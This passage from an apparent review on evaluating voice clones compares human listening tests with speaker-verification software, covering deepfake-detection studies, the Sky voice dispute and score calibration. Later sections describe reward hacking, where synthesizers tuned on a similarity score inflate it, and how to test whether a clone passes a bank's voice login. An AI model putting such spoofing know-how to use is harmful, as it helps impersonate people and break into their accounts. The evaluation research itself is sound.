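The comparison between languages has the same weakness, because the speaker changed along with the language. Accuracy differed by only 1.8 points, and Mai and colleagues conclude that deepfakes are equally hard to detect in English and Mandarin. But if fakes were easier to detect in Mandarin and VITS happened to copy the Mandarin speaker better, the two effects could cancel out.

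Listeners might also have got used to the woman's voice over 20 clips and started to notice when it sounded wrong. There is little sign of this, since accuracy was no higher at the end than at the beginning.

Studies need many speakers per language, and the analysis has to treat them as a sample, as in the mixed-effects model described earlier. Lavan and colleagues used 40 speakers and included a term for each recording. The choice of speaker matters at least as much in a lineup, where it affects both how well people remember the target voice and how well the model copies it.

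### Real and fake clips from different sources

If the real clips come from one collection of recordings and the fakes from another, listeners can tell them apart by the microphone or the type of speech. Müller and Choong took their real clips from LJSpeech, In-the-Wild and ASVspoof 5. LJSpeech has recordings of one woman reading, whose voice Mai and colleagues also used in their English experiment. In-the-Wild has clips of public figures from the internet, and ASVspoof 5 is a dataset for testing deepfake detectors. Most of the fakes came from ASVspoof 5 and MLAAD, a collection based on audiobook recordings that weren't among the real clips.

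Mismatched sources can raise or lower accuracy. With feedback after every round, players could learn that noisy interviews were usually real. They might also mistake a clean, real studio recording for a synthetic one. Players caught 86% of the fakes from ASVspoof 5, a far higher share than for any type of system mentioned above. This could reflect the sound of that collection as well as the quality of its fakes.

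The 2021 game used fakes from an older collection, ASVspoof 2019, so its real clips were probably different too. Some of the fall in accuracy on real clips since then could therefore be due to the change in recordings. The published data from the 2026 game include the source of every real clip, so other researchers could check whether the errors are concentrated in one collection.

The fix is to make each fake from a real recording in the study and have it say the same words. *What Counts as Real?* (2026), a paper on deepfake detectors, shows that researchers could do this with the MLAAD dataset. The paper matched 2,575 of the original audiobook recordings with synthetic versions of the same sentences from ten systems, and converted all the audio to the same sample rate.

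Mai and colleagues also matched speaker and sentence, which let them test pairs. When listeners heard the real and fake versions of a sentence and had to pick the fake, they were right 86% of the time, compared with 70% for single clips. Some of that gain comes from hearing two clips, since a listener with the d′ of about 1.07 implied by the single-clip results should get about 78% of pairs right. The remaining eight points may come from hearing the same words twice, or because a tendency to answer "real" or "fake" doesn't matter when one clip must be fake.

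Using only one kind of real speech is another problem. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) recommends testing detection software against several kinds, because one kind leaves out the variety of phone calls, conversations and regional accents. Listening studies could likewise report the false-alarm rate for each kind, since people who accept an audiobook as real may doubt a call on a bad phone line.

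Source mismatch can also ruin a lineup. If the target's recordings come from a podcast and all eight foils come from police interviews, listeners may pick the podcast voice whether it is real or cloned. An experimenter can test for this by asking people who have never heard the target to group the nine clips by where they think each was recorded.

### Warnings and the expected share of fakes

Listeners in a realness study know that some clips are fake, and may guess how many. Barrington and colleagues played two real and two cloned examples at the start but didn't tell listeners that half of the test clips would be clones. Their listeners leaned slightly towards answering "real", with a c of about 0.09. San Segundo and colleagues also found that listeners leaned towards "real".

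Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested how the share of fakes affects accuracy. They showed 1,006 people speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, of which either 20% or 80% were fake. Nobody learned the share or got feedback until the end. People were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fakes when 80% were fake than when 20% were. Overall accuracy didn't reliably change.

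People called a given speech fake less often when there were more fakes. Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect so many fakes and limit how often they answer "fake". Players in the online game got feedback and could correct such an expectation, so a high share of fakes may have made them answer "fake" more often. Groh and colleagues' results combine text, audio and video, and the effect could differ for audio alone.

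In another experiment by Groh and colleagues, 200 people saw or heard the same kinds of speeches and wrote down what came to mind, without being asked about authenticity. Their comments expressed suspicion about 13.0% of the synthetic audio clips and 8.6% of the real ones. When people were asked whether clips were real or fake, accuracy on audio was about 65%. Some people may have had doubts that they didn't write down, but the direct question clearly prompts scrutiny that is rare without it.

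Half of these people had first seen an obvious deepfake video. Seeing it raised suspicion of real speeches by 6.3 points and of fake ones by 7.4, although the second increase could be due to chance. Since suspicion of both rose, the result suggests that the video changed people's bias more than their ability to tell real speeches from fake ones.

Examples and training do little to improve listeners' ability to tell real voices from fake ones. Mai and colleagues played some listeners five fakes beforehand, which raised their confidence-weighted accuracy by 3.8 points. Neuroscience News' *Deepfake Detection* describes an experiment in which 30 listeners improved only minimally after about 12 minutes of hearing voices labelled "human" or "AI".

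Some instructions have no visible effect. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) told some of their 47 listeners that the clips came from a promising new technology and others that they came from someone attacking the platform's users. Listeners given the hostile version marked two percentage points less of the synthetic speech as fake, with a margin of error of about nine points. All of the listeners were searching for artificial passages, which Erscoi and Kinnunen say probably made them suspicious regardless of which version they read.

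An experimenter can separate these effects by giving one group no warning, telling a second that some clips may be fake, and telling a third the true share of fakes. The unwarned group should answer an open question first and be asked directly whether the voices are real only at the end. If the aim is to estimate how people behave outside the laboratory, fakes should also be much rarer than the usual 50%.

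In a lineup, the experimenter should leave AI out of the instructions where possible and ask listeners afterwards whether they suspected a clone. Excluding those who did would bias the result, since a bad clone arouses more suspicion than a good one. The main analysis should instead include everyone, with the number of suspicious listeners reported for each condition.

### Attention

Listeners in these studies concentrate on judging the voices, while someone who answers the phone may also be cooking dinner. Barrington and colleagues suspect that less attentive people would be easier to fool. Gohsen and colleagues tested this with 30 volunteers, who judged real and cloned voices of four newsreaders. For half of the clips, the volunteers also watched a digit on a screen that changed every 0.8 seconds and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

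Average accuracy was 68% without the digits and 66% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published figures give a margin of error of about five or six points, so the digits could still have lowered accuracy by seven points. The digit task was also easy. Only 11 of the 30 participants said that judging the voices was easier without it, and six said it was harder without it. The experiment therefore shows that a small distraction probably has no large effect, but it did not test people who were driving or panicking.

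The same volunteers then watched eight news videos in which the newsreader was never visible, and accuracy rose to 75%. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus may help people focus. But the videos always came after 48 audio clips, so practice could also have helped. Accuracy had already risen from 65% to 68% between the first and second halves of the audio experiment, though that rise could be due to chance. Each person's video score was also noisy because it came from only eight videos.

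Showing the videos first to half of the volunteers would separate the effect of practice from the effect of video. To test attention, the second task should be hard enough that people do noticeably worse at it when they also have to judge voices. Otherwise, they may have had attention to spare.

Distraction could matter more in a lineup, because listeners have to store the voice in memory before they can recognize it. One group could do a second task while first hearing the target speaker, to represent people who never paid much attention to the real person's voice. Another group could do the task while hearing the lineup, to represent people who are busy when the fake call comes. Both groups need real-voice and foil-only lineups under the same conditions, since distraction may also make people miss the real speaker or pick a stranger.

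## Human judges or speaker verification scores

Listeners get distracted, grow suspicious and improve with practice. Automatic speaker verification (ASV) software has none of these problems and can score thousands of clones in a few hours, so most papers on speech synthesis use it to measure how closely a clone resembles its target. However, ASV scores only roughly follow listeners' judgements, and some differences that people notice barely affect the scores.

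### From recording to score

ASV software first converts each recording, whatever its length, into a speaker embedding, which is a list of numbers (192 in several widely used models). Developers train the model on labelled recordings of thousands of people to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people. The individual numbers needn't correspond to anything a listener could name, such as pitch or hoarseness.

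The software then calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a, and |b| is the same for b. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the target speaker's was (3, 4). A new recording with the embedding (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a foil with the embedding (5, 0) would score 15 / 25 = 0.6.

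To turn the score into a decision, the software needs a threshold. Raising it lets in fewer impostors but locks out more genuine speakers, as in this invented example:

| Threshold | Same-speaker pairs rejected | Different-speaker pairs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 1% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, which here is 5%. Four of the eleven models that Tang and Groh tested had an EER below 2% on real recordings, even though the pairs of different speakers were demographically matched. Listeners made each kind of error on more than a quarter of the same pairs. The software is much better than people at determining who really spoke, which is a drawback in a test of impersonation because the test has to predict people's mistakes.

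### Similarity scores in synthesis papers

Papers on speech synthesis usually report the average cosine similarity between clones and real recordings of their targets, which they call SIM. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes SIM as one of two standard automatic measures, along with the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong. But papers don't all calculate SIM with the same software. JD.com's *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) uses a model based on WavLM, and *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) uses one called ERes2Net.

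The choice of software can completely change the number. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* scored the same clones of Mandarin speakers with five models. These are the average similarities for speakers with a standard accent, converted from the published distances:

| | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clone and real recording | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Two real clips of the same speaker | 0.66 | 0.95 |

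A developer who reported only the 0.94 would seem to have a nearly perfect clone. But x-vector gives high scores to almost everything. Its average similarity across all of Tang and Groh's pairs works out at about 0.95, although most of those pairs contained a blend of two voices or two different people. (The languages differ, so this is only a loose comparison.)

Comparing two real clips of the same person shows how much of a clone's shortfall from 1 is ordinary variation in that person's voice. With ECAPA-TDNN, two real clips score 0.66, so a clone that scores 0.58 is only 0.08 below real speech.

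To judge how much better, an experimenter also needs the scores of foils from the same software. Baseline-corrected acceptance works with average similarities in place of pick rates. If foils averaged 0.10, the clone would score (0.58 − 0.10) / (0.66 − 0.10) = 0.86. If they were close matches averaging 0.40, it would score about 0.7. (Both foil averages are invented, because the study didn't compare different speakers.)

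Other papers report an EER, but use it differently. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* that the software has to separate pairs of real recordings from pairs of a real recording and a clone. An EER of 50% means it can't separate them at all, so developers of clones want a high EER, unlike developers of ASV software.

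This version uses real pairs but no foils. An EER of 2% means the software can nearly always tell the clones from the target's real recordings, but it doesn't show whether the clones sound like someone else or like the target speaking through a cheap microphone.

### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

Software can also run a lineup by scoring how closely each of many candidate voices matches a given voice, then ranking the candidates. Researchers at Arizona State University did something like this in May 2024, after the actress Scarlett Johansson said that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, was "eerily similar" to hers. Johansson had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her* and had declined to license her voice to OpenAI. OpenAI said that Sky was the voice of another professional actress, speaking in her own voice, but paused its use of Sky (Fortune, 2024).

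At NPR's request, the researchers used several AI models to compare Sky's voice with those of Johansson and about 600 other professional actresses. According to Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98% of the other actresses' voices were, but the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as even closer. Sky and Johansson had the same estimated vocal-tract length, but Sky's voice was slightly higher, less breathy and more expressive. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

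Including other actresses makes this result far more informative than a similarity score alone. If 98% of the 600 were less similar to Sky than Johansson was, about a dozen were at least as similar, so the resemblance was strong but not unique. The percentage still depends on who was in the comparison. Actresses of all ages and accents include many who sound nothing like Sky, and Johansson might have ranked much lower among women chosen for their similar voices.

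The published account also lacks a score for a real match. The obvious way to get one was to compare Sky with other recordings of the actress who voiced it, but OpenAI wouldn't name her. Comparing two separate recordings of Johansson would also have shown roughly how high a real match scores.

IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024) reports that DeepMedia, a commercial firm, found no evidence of a match using its own software. This doesn't contradict the university's finding, because a voice can be closer to Johansson's than 98% of actresses' voices are and still fall below the threshold for a same-person match. But DeepMedia sells such software, and the article gives no scores.

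Both analyses provide evidence about whether Sky was made from Johansson's voice. But the public argument was largely about whether people would think Sky's voice was hers, and neither analysis used human listeners to test this.

### Pitch and timbre without rhythm

Carbonneau and colleagues tested what speaker embeddings contain. They measured 11 features, including average pitch, breathiness and speaking rate, in recordings from about 1,200 speakers. For each of seven ASV models, they then tried to predict each feature from the embedding alone, using a regression. If the regression can predict a feature for speakers who weren't in its training data, the embedding must contain information about that feature.

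The embeddings predicted average pitch and several measures of voice quality well. They did poorly on speaking rate, the length of voiced and unvoiced sounds, and how much pitch and loudness varied. ASV models are trained only to tell speakers apart, so if pitch and timbre are enough for that, their training doesn't reward encoding rhythm. The older x-vector model contained more information about rhythm than newer models that are better at verification.

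Listeners notice differences in pitch variation that speaker verification scores may miss. In *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) reduced the pitch variation in real recordings to 30% of the original, leaving timing and loudness unchanged. Listeners rated these recordings as much less similar to the speaker than the unaltered ones, and about as similar as clones from two open-source systems. The researchers didn't score the clips with speaker verification software, but embeddings that hardly encode pitch variation would probably change little. The experiment had only three speakers and 27 listeners, so the effect may be larger or smaller for other voices.

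To measure rhythm separately, Carbonneau and colleagues developed U3D (Unit Duration Distribution Distance). A speech model divides recordings into short sounds, which are grouped into phoneme-like types, such as vowels and stops, plus silence, and the software records how long each sound lasts. For each type, it measures how far the clone's durations would have to shift to match the real speaker's, then averages the results. U3D would still detect a difference between two speakers with the same average vowel length if only one of them mixed very long and very short vowels.

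| Recordings compared | Average U3D distance | Without silences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same speaker | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Two speakers with similar speaking rates | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Two random speakers | 21.5 | 11.6 |

U3D distinguishes speakers whom speaking rate alone would not. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows that much of the difference comes from pauses, which may depend on how someone was reading that day or how an engineer trimmed the recording. U3D still distinguishes speakers without the pauses. But all the speakers were real people reading aloud, and nobody has yet shown that listeners are more likely to accept a clone with a lower U3D distance, so the measure is a useful addition to a similarity score but can't yet replace listeners.

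### Noise, tone and length

Embeddings also contain information that has nothing to do with the speaker. Carbonneau and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting one person's recordings into two groups and asking whether ASV software could separate them. Since both groups come from the same person, the EER should be 50%. They then altered one group or sorted the recordings by length:

| Difference between the two groups | EER across seven models |
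| --- | --- |
| None | 50–51% |
| Short recordings in one, long in the other | 30–39% |
| Faint white noise added to one (40 dB below the speech) | 42–48% |
| Moderate noise (20 dB below) | 15–38% |
| Noise as loud as the speech | 1–10% |
| High frequencies weakened in one | 1–44% |
| The same, after matching the tone again | 45–50% |
| Different speakers | 0–5% |

When noise was as loud as the speech, the software told apart two recordings of the same person almost as reliably as recordings of two different people. Few clones are that noisy, but even moderate noise had a substantial effect.

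Clones can also score lower because they are cleaner than the original. If a model clones a voice from a phone recording and removes the hiss, the software may treat the missing hiss as a difference in identity. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* argues more broadly that embeddings aren't fixed identity codes, and that software that does well on one benchmark can do much worse on recordings made under other conditions.

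Carbonneau and colleagues recommend having the clone speak the same texts as the real recordings, which keeps the lengths similar. They also recommend measuring the noise in both sets and adjusting the clone's tone to match the real recordings. The second-to-last row of the table shows that tone matching works well.

An experimenter should make these adjustments only to the recordings that the software scores, and should report the unadjusted scores too. If a model always produces dull, muffled speech, listeners will hear that, so a test of whether the model fools them should leave the muffling in. An easy way to check the setup is to run the comparison on two groups of real recordings first. If the EER isn't close to 50%, the software is responding to something other than the speaker.

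### Tuning a synthesizer on the scorer

Some developers now train their models to raise the kind of score that papers use to evaluate them. The model generates several versions of a sentence, ASV software scores each one, and further training makes the high-scoring versions more likely. In *SwanVoice* (2026), half of the reward is the cosine similarity between the generated speech and the reference recording, and the other half is for correct pronunciation. JD.com's developers first gave word accuracy five times the weight of speaker similarity and reversed the ratio later in training.

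A higher score after such training may mean that the clone sounds more like its target, or that the model has learned to produce features that raise the score without making the voice more convincing to people. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) notes the general danger of optimizing too hard for an imperfect measure, which researchers call reward hacking. In the Japanese speech paper mentioned above, for example, a model rewarded for correct pronunciation began to draw out its speech severely. A penalty for straying too far from the original model largely prevented this.

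A drawn-out voice is easy to notice. An inflated similarity score is not, because the clone may sound just as good as before.

It's unclear how large this inflation usually is, but selecting high-scoring clones produces some even without training. Among Tang and Groh's clones, the best verification model's scores correlated at 0.513 with listeners' answers, or about 0.67 after allowing for chance variation in those answers. A clone that the software scored two standard deviations above average would therefore be only about 1.3 above average with listeners. If a developer reported only such clones, about a third of their apparent advantage would disappear when people judged them. Training could inflate the score further, because it can produce kinds of speech that the original model never generated.

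Evaluating a model with the same software that supplied its reward is the worst case. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward from a version of WavLM fine-tuned for speaker verification, and WavLM is also commonly used to calculate SIM. JD.com's description of its reward doesn't name the speaker model. Using different software for evaluation helps somewhat, but ASV models tend to make similar mistakes, as explained in the discussion of choosing foils by embedding.

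The better check is to have listeners judge clones from before and after the tuning. If the rise in similarity scores would normally increase listeners' acceptance rate by ten percentage points, but the rate rises by only two, most of the improvement in the scores is inflation.

### How well scores predict listeners' answers

Tang and Groh compared each model's similarity scores with the share of listeners who answered "same" for each pair. The best model, resemblyzer, had a correlation of 0.656. No model could reach 1, because most pairs had only about ten listeners, and another ten would have answered a little differently. Tang and Groh split the listeners into random halves and estimated that 70.5% of the variance in the answers was consistent between listeners. Resemblyzer explained 43% of the total variance (0.656 squared), which is 61% of the most that any model could explain.

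The correlation depends heavily on which pairs are included:

| Pairs | Resemblyzer's correlation with listeners | Share of explainable variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 0.656 | 61% |
| Real recordings only | 0.859 | – |
| Two different real recordings of one speaker | 0.650 | 49% |
| Real recording and clone of the same speaker | 0.513 | 45% |

The 0.859 is high partly because it includes the easy task of telling same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs. Among same-speaker pairs alone, resemblyzer explains only about half of the explainable variation, and it does nearly as well with clones as with real voices. So most of its difficulty with clones comes from predicting which recordings people will accept, a problem it also has with real speech.

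By a rough estimate from these figures, resemblyzer's score for clones is about as informative as the average answer of six listeners. Ten listeners would do better, and adding more would keep reducing their error, while running the same software again wouldn't reduce its error.

#### Accuracy at verification is a poor guide

Resemblyzer had an equal error rate (EER) of 12% on real recordings, while the four most accurate models had EERs below 2%. Resemblyzer still agreed with listeners at least as well as any of those four did, so a developer would not get closer agreement with people by choosing the software with the lowest EER.

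In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by training five types of ASV model with seven methods each and comparing the models' scores with human ratings of how similar different speakers sounded. Across the 35 combinations, the correlation between EER and agreement with listeners was only 0.07. The training method mattered much more. For every type of model, scores from the best method agreed with listeners' ratings more than three times as well as scores from the worst.

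The worst methods train the model to sort recordings into thousands of named speakers and to keep each speaker far from the others. This helps with verification but discards information about which speakers sound alike. The best methods compare a recording with the average of a speaker's other recordings, and the resulting embeddings vary along fewer independent dimensions. Human judgements of voices also seem to depend on relatively few dimensions.

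When Chen and colleagues cut one model's embeddings from 192 numbers to three, the correlation between its scores and listeners' ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.74. EERs also rose, to between 13% and 37%, which would make such a model useless to a bank. The experiment used only real recordings of different people, with about two ratings per pair, so it's uncertain whether the same change would help with clones. But the result fits Tang and Groh's finding that, on pairs of different speakers, resemblyzer's scores matched listeners' judgments better than those of the four models trained with one of these sorting methods.

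Resemblyzer isn't the best choice for every test, though, because it was also the software most affected by tone in Carbonneau and colleagues' experiment. Weakening the high frequencies was enough to make it separate recordings of the same speaker with an EER of 1%. It might match listeners well on podcast recordings but fail to on phone recordings.

#### High scores for synthetic speech

Tang and Groh also tested whether a score means the same thing for real and synthetic speech. They fitted a line relating scores to listeners' answers on real pairs, then applied it to pairs with a clone or a blend of two clones. For all eleven models, the line was too steep, so it predicted too many "same" answers for synthetic pairs with high scores. With resemblyzer, when similarity rose by 0.1, the share of "same" answers rose by about 25 percentage points for real speech but only about 19 for synthetic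 speech.

More than 90% of those synthetic pairs contained blends, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary clones than it seems. In the small follow-up with CosyVoice 2, which used clones without blends, the six models trained on speaker labels again gave lines that were too steep, but with ten speakers the difference could have been due to chance.

The gap is clearer when the software has to accept or reject a voice. When a clone counted as its target, the four most accurate models had equal error rates of 3.0% to 4.6% on pairs with clones. At the thresholds that produce those rates, the models would accept at least 95% of the clones as the target, while Tang and Groh's listeners accepted 59%.

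### Ratings and distances for accented speakers

In the Mandarin experiment, listeners and software judged the same audio, so their judgments can be compared directly. The researchers used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers with a standard accent and 20 with heavy regional accents. Sixty-seven native Mandarin speakers then rated how similar each clone sounded to the original. The researchers excluded anyone from the accented speakers' dialect regions so that the accents would be unfamiliar to all the listeners.

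Software and listeners agreed about the systems. Clones from AnyVoice and MiniMax were closer to the originals than those from ElevenLabs on both measures.

Human ratings and ASV scores seemed to differ on accented speakers. Listeners rated clones of these speakers as less similar to the originals. All five ASV models also measured larger distances between these clones and the originals, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. But real recordings of accented speakers also differed more from one another. When the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation, the difference in ASV distances between the two groups of speakers disappeared.

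The researchers conclude that the distances don't fully capture what listeners hear as identity. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because they corrected the software's distances for variation between real recordings but didn't correct the listeners' ratings. Nobody had rated two real recordings of the same person, and listeners might have given accented speakers lower ratings for those pairs too. Without the correction, the software's distances show the same trend as the listeners' ratings.

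The corrected distances are also imprecise. For ECAPA-TDNN, the difference between the groups was −0.005, with a margin of error of about 0.05. The average extra distance caused by cloning was about 0.08, so the data don't rule out a fairly large effect of accent. The accented recordings came from a different collection, so style or recording conditions could explain some of their variation.

Adding a few pairs of real recordings to the listening test would have shown whether the software missed something. Until someone does this, the safest way to evaluate clones of accented speakers is to have listeners who know the accent judge them, and to check separately whether the clones keep the accent.

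### What software does better

Speaker verification scores take much less effort to collect than human judgments. Tang and Groh extracted embeddings from 9,900 recordings with all eleven models on one laptop, in about a day of processing time. The human judgments required 1,290 listeners.

The same software also gives a recording the same score every time, so a developer can compare new clones with archived ones without worrying that listeners have become more suspicious. Individual listeners aren't very consistent. When a listener in Tang and Groh's study judged two blends of the same two voices in the same proportions, made from different recordings, the two answers matched 66% of the time. Answers from two different listeners would have matched 58% of the time.

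A good ASV model also agrees with the majority of listeners more often than most individual listeners do. Resemblyzer agreed with the majority on 79% of pairs, a higher rate than that of 72% of individual listeners, each compared with the majority of the others. This is a good reason not to let one engineer decide whether a clone is convincing. It doesn't show that software beats a listening test, which averages many people's answers. Tang and Groh also had to use listeners' answers to choose Resemblyzer's threshold.

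However, the software may work better for some groups of speakers than for others. For every model, the correlation between the software's scores and listeners' judgments differed by 0.11 to 0.17 between the best and worst of five dialect groups, and the same group had the lowest correlation for ten of the eleven models. Each group had only 20 speakers, so these differences could be due to chance, but an experimenter should check for them before relying on one score for everyone.

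Speaker verification scores also give little indication of when the software is likely to be wrong. A score's distance from the threshold correlated only weakly with agreement among listeners (at most 0.34).

### Choosing by use

If the concern is that a clone might deceive people, human listeners have to judge it. An automatic speaker verification (ASV) score doesn't account for how well listeners know the voice or whom they expect to hear. The score therefore can't establish whether they would accept the clone, and a low score may only reflect a noisy line.

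To test whether a clone could get past a bank's voice login, the experimenter should use ASV, because listeners' opinions are irrelevant. The test should use the software and threshold that the bank uses, over a phone line and together with any deepfake detector. The EER is less useful because the bank may choose a stricter threshold than the one at which the two error rates are equal. The experimenter should report how often the system accepts the customer, the clone and similar-sounding strangers. Allowing more attempts also raises the clone's chance of getting in. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 27% of the time.

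Tuning a voice clone against speaker verification software may raise its score without making it sound more convincing to people. But if a bank uses similar software, the higher score could reflect a real ability to get into an account.

A third use is screening, when a developer has too many clones for listeners to judge them all. The developer can calibrate the software by having listeners judge a sample of clones and fitting a curve that turns a score into an estimated acceptance rate:

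estimated acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^−(α × similarity + β))

The listeners' answers determine α and β. If α were 12 and β were −9.3 (invented values), about 29% of listeners would accept a clone with a similarity of 0.7, 57% would accept one at 0.8, and 82% would accept one at 0.9. Tang and Groh used the same kind of curve to predict the majority's answer. Resemblyzer's raw scores were about 34 percentage points above the listeners' acceptance rate on average, and its calibrated predictions were off by about three points.

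The sample should consist of clones from the model under test, because a curve fitted to real speech would overestimate acceptance. The speakers used to check the curve should differ from those used to fit it. A new version of the model needs a new sample, especially if its developers tuned it on speaker similarity.

Calibrated scores can also make an estimate of average acceptance slightly more precise. Suppose a developer scores 2,000 clones and has ten listeners judge each of 200 chosen at random. The developer can take the average prediction for all 2,000 and correct it by the average error on the 200. With the correlation that Tang and Groh found for clones, the margin of error would fall from about 3.2 percentage points to 2.8, about the same improvement as having listeners judge a third more clones.

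Software saves more work when the developer is looking for the few most convincing clones. It can rank all 2,000, and listeners can then judge the top 100, along with a random sample of the rest to catch any that the software underrates. The developer should report the listeners' acceptance rates for the top 100, because selecting clones by similarity score partly inflates the scores of those selected.
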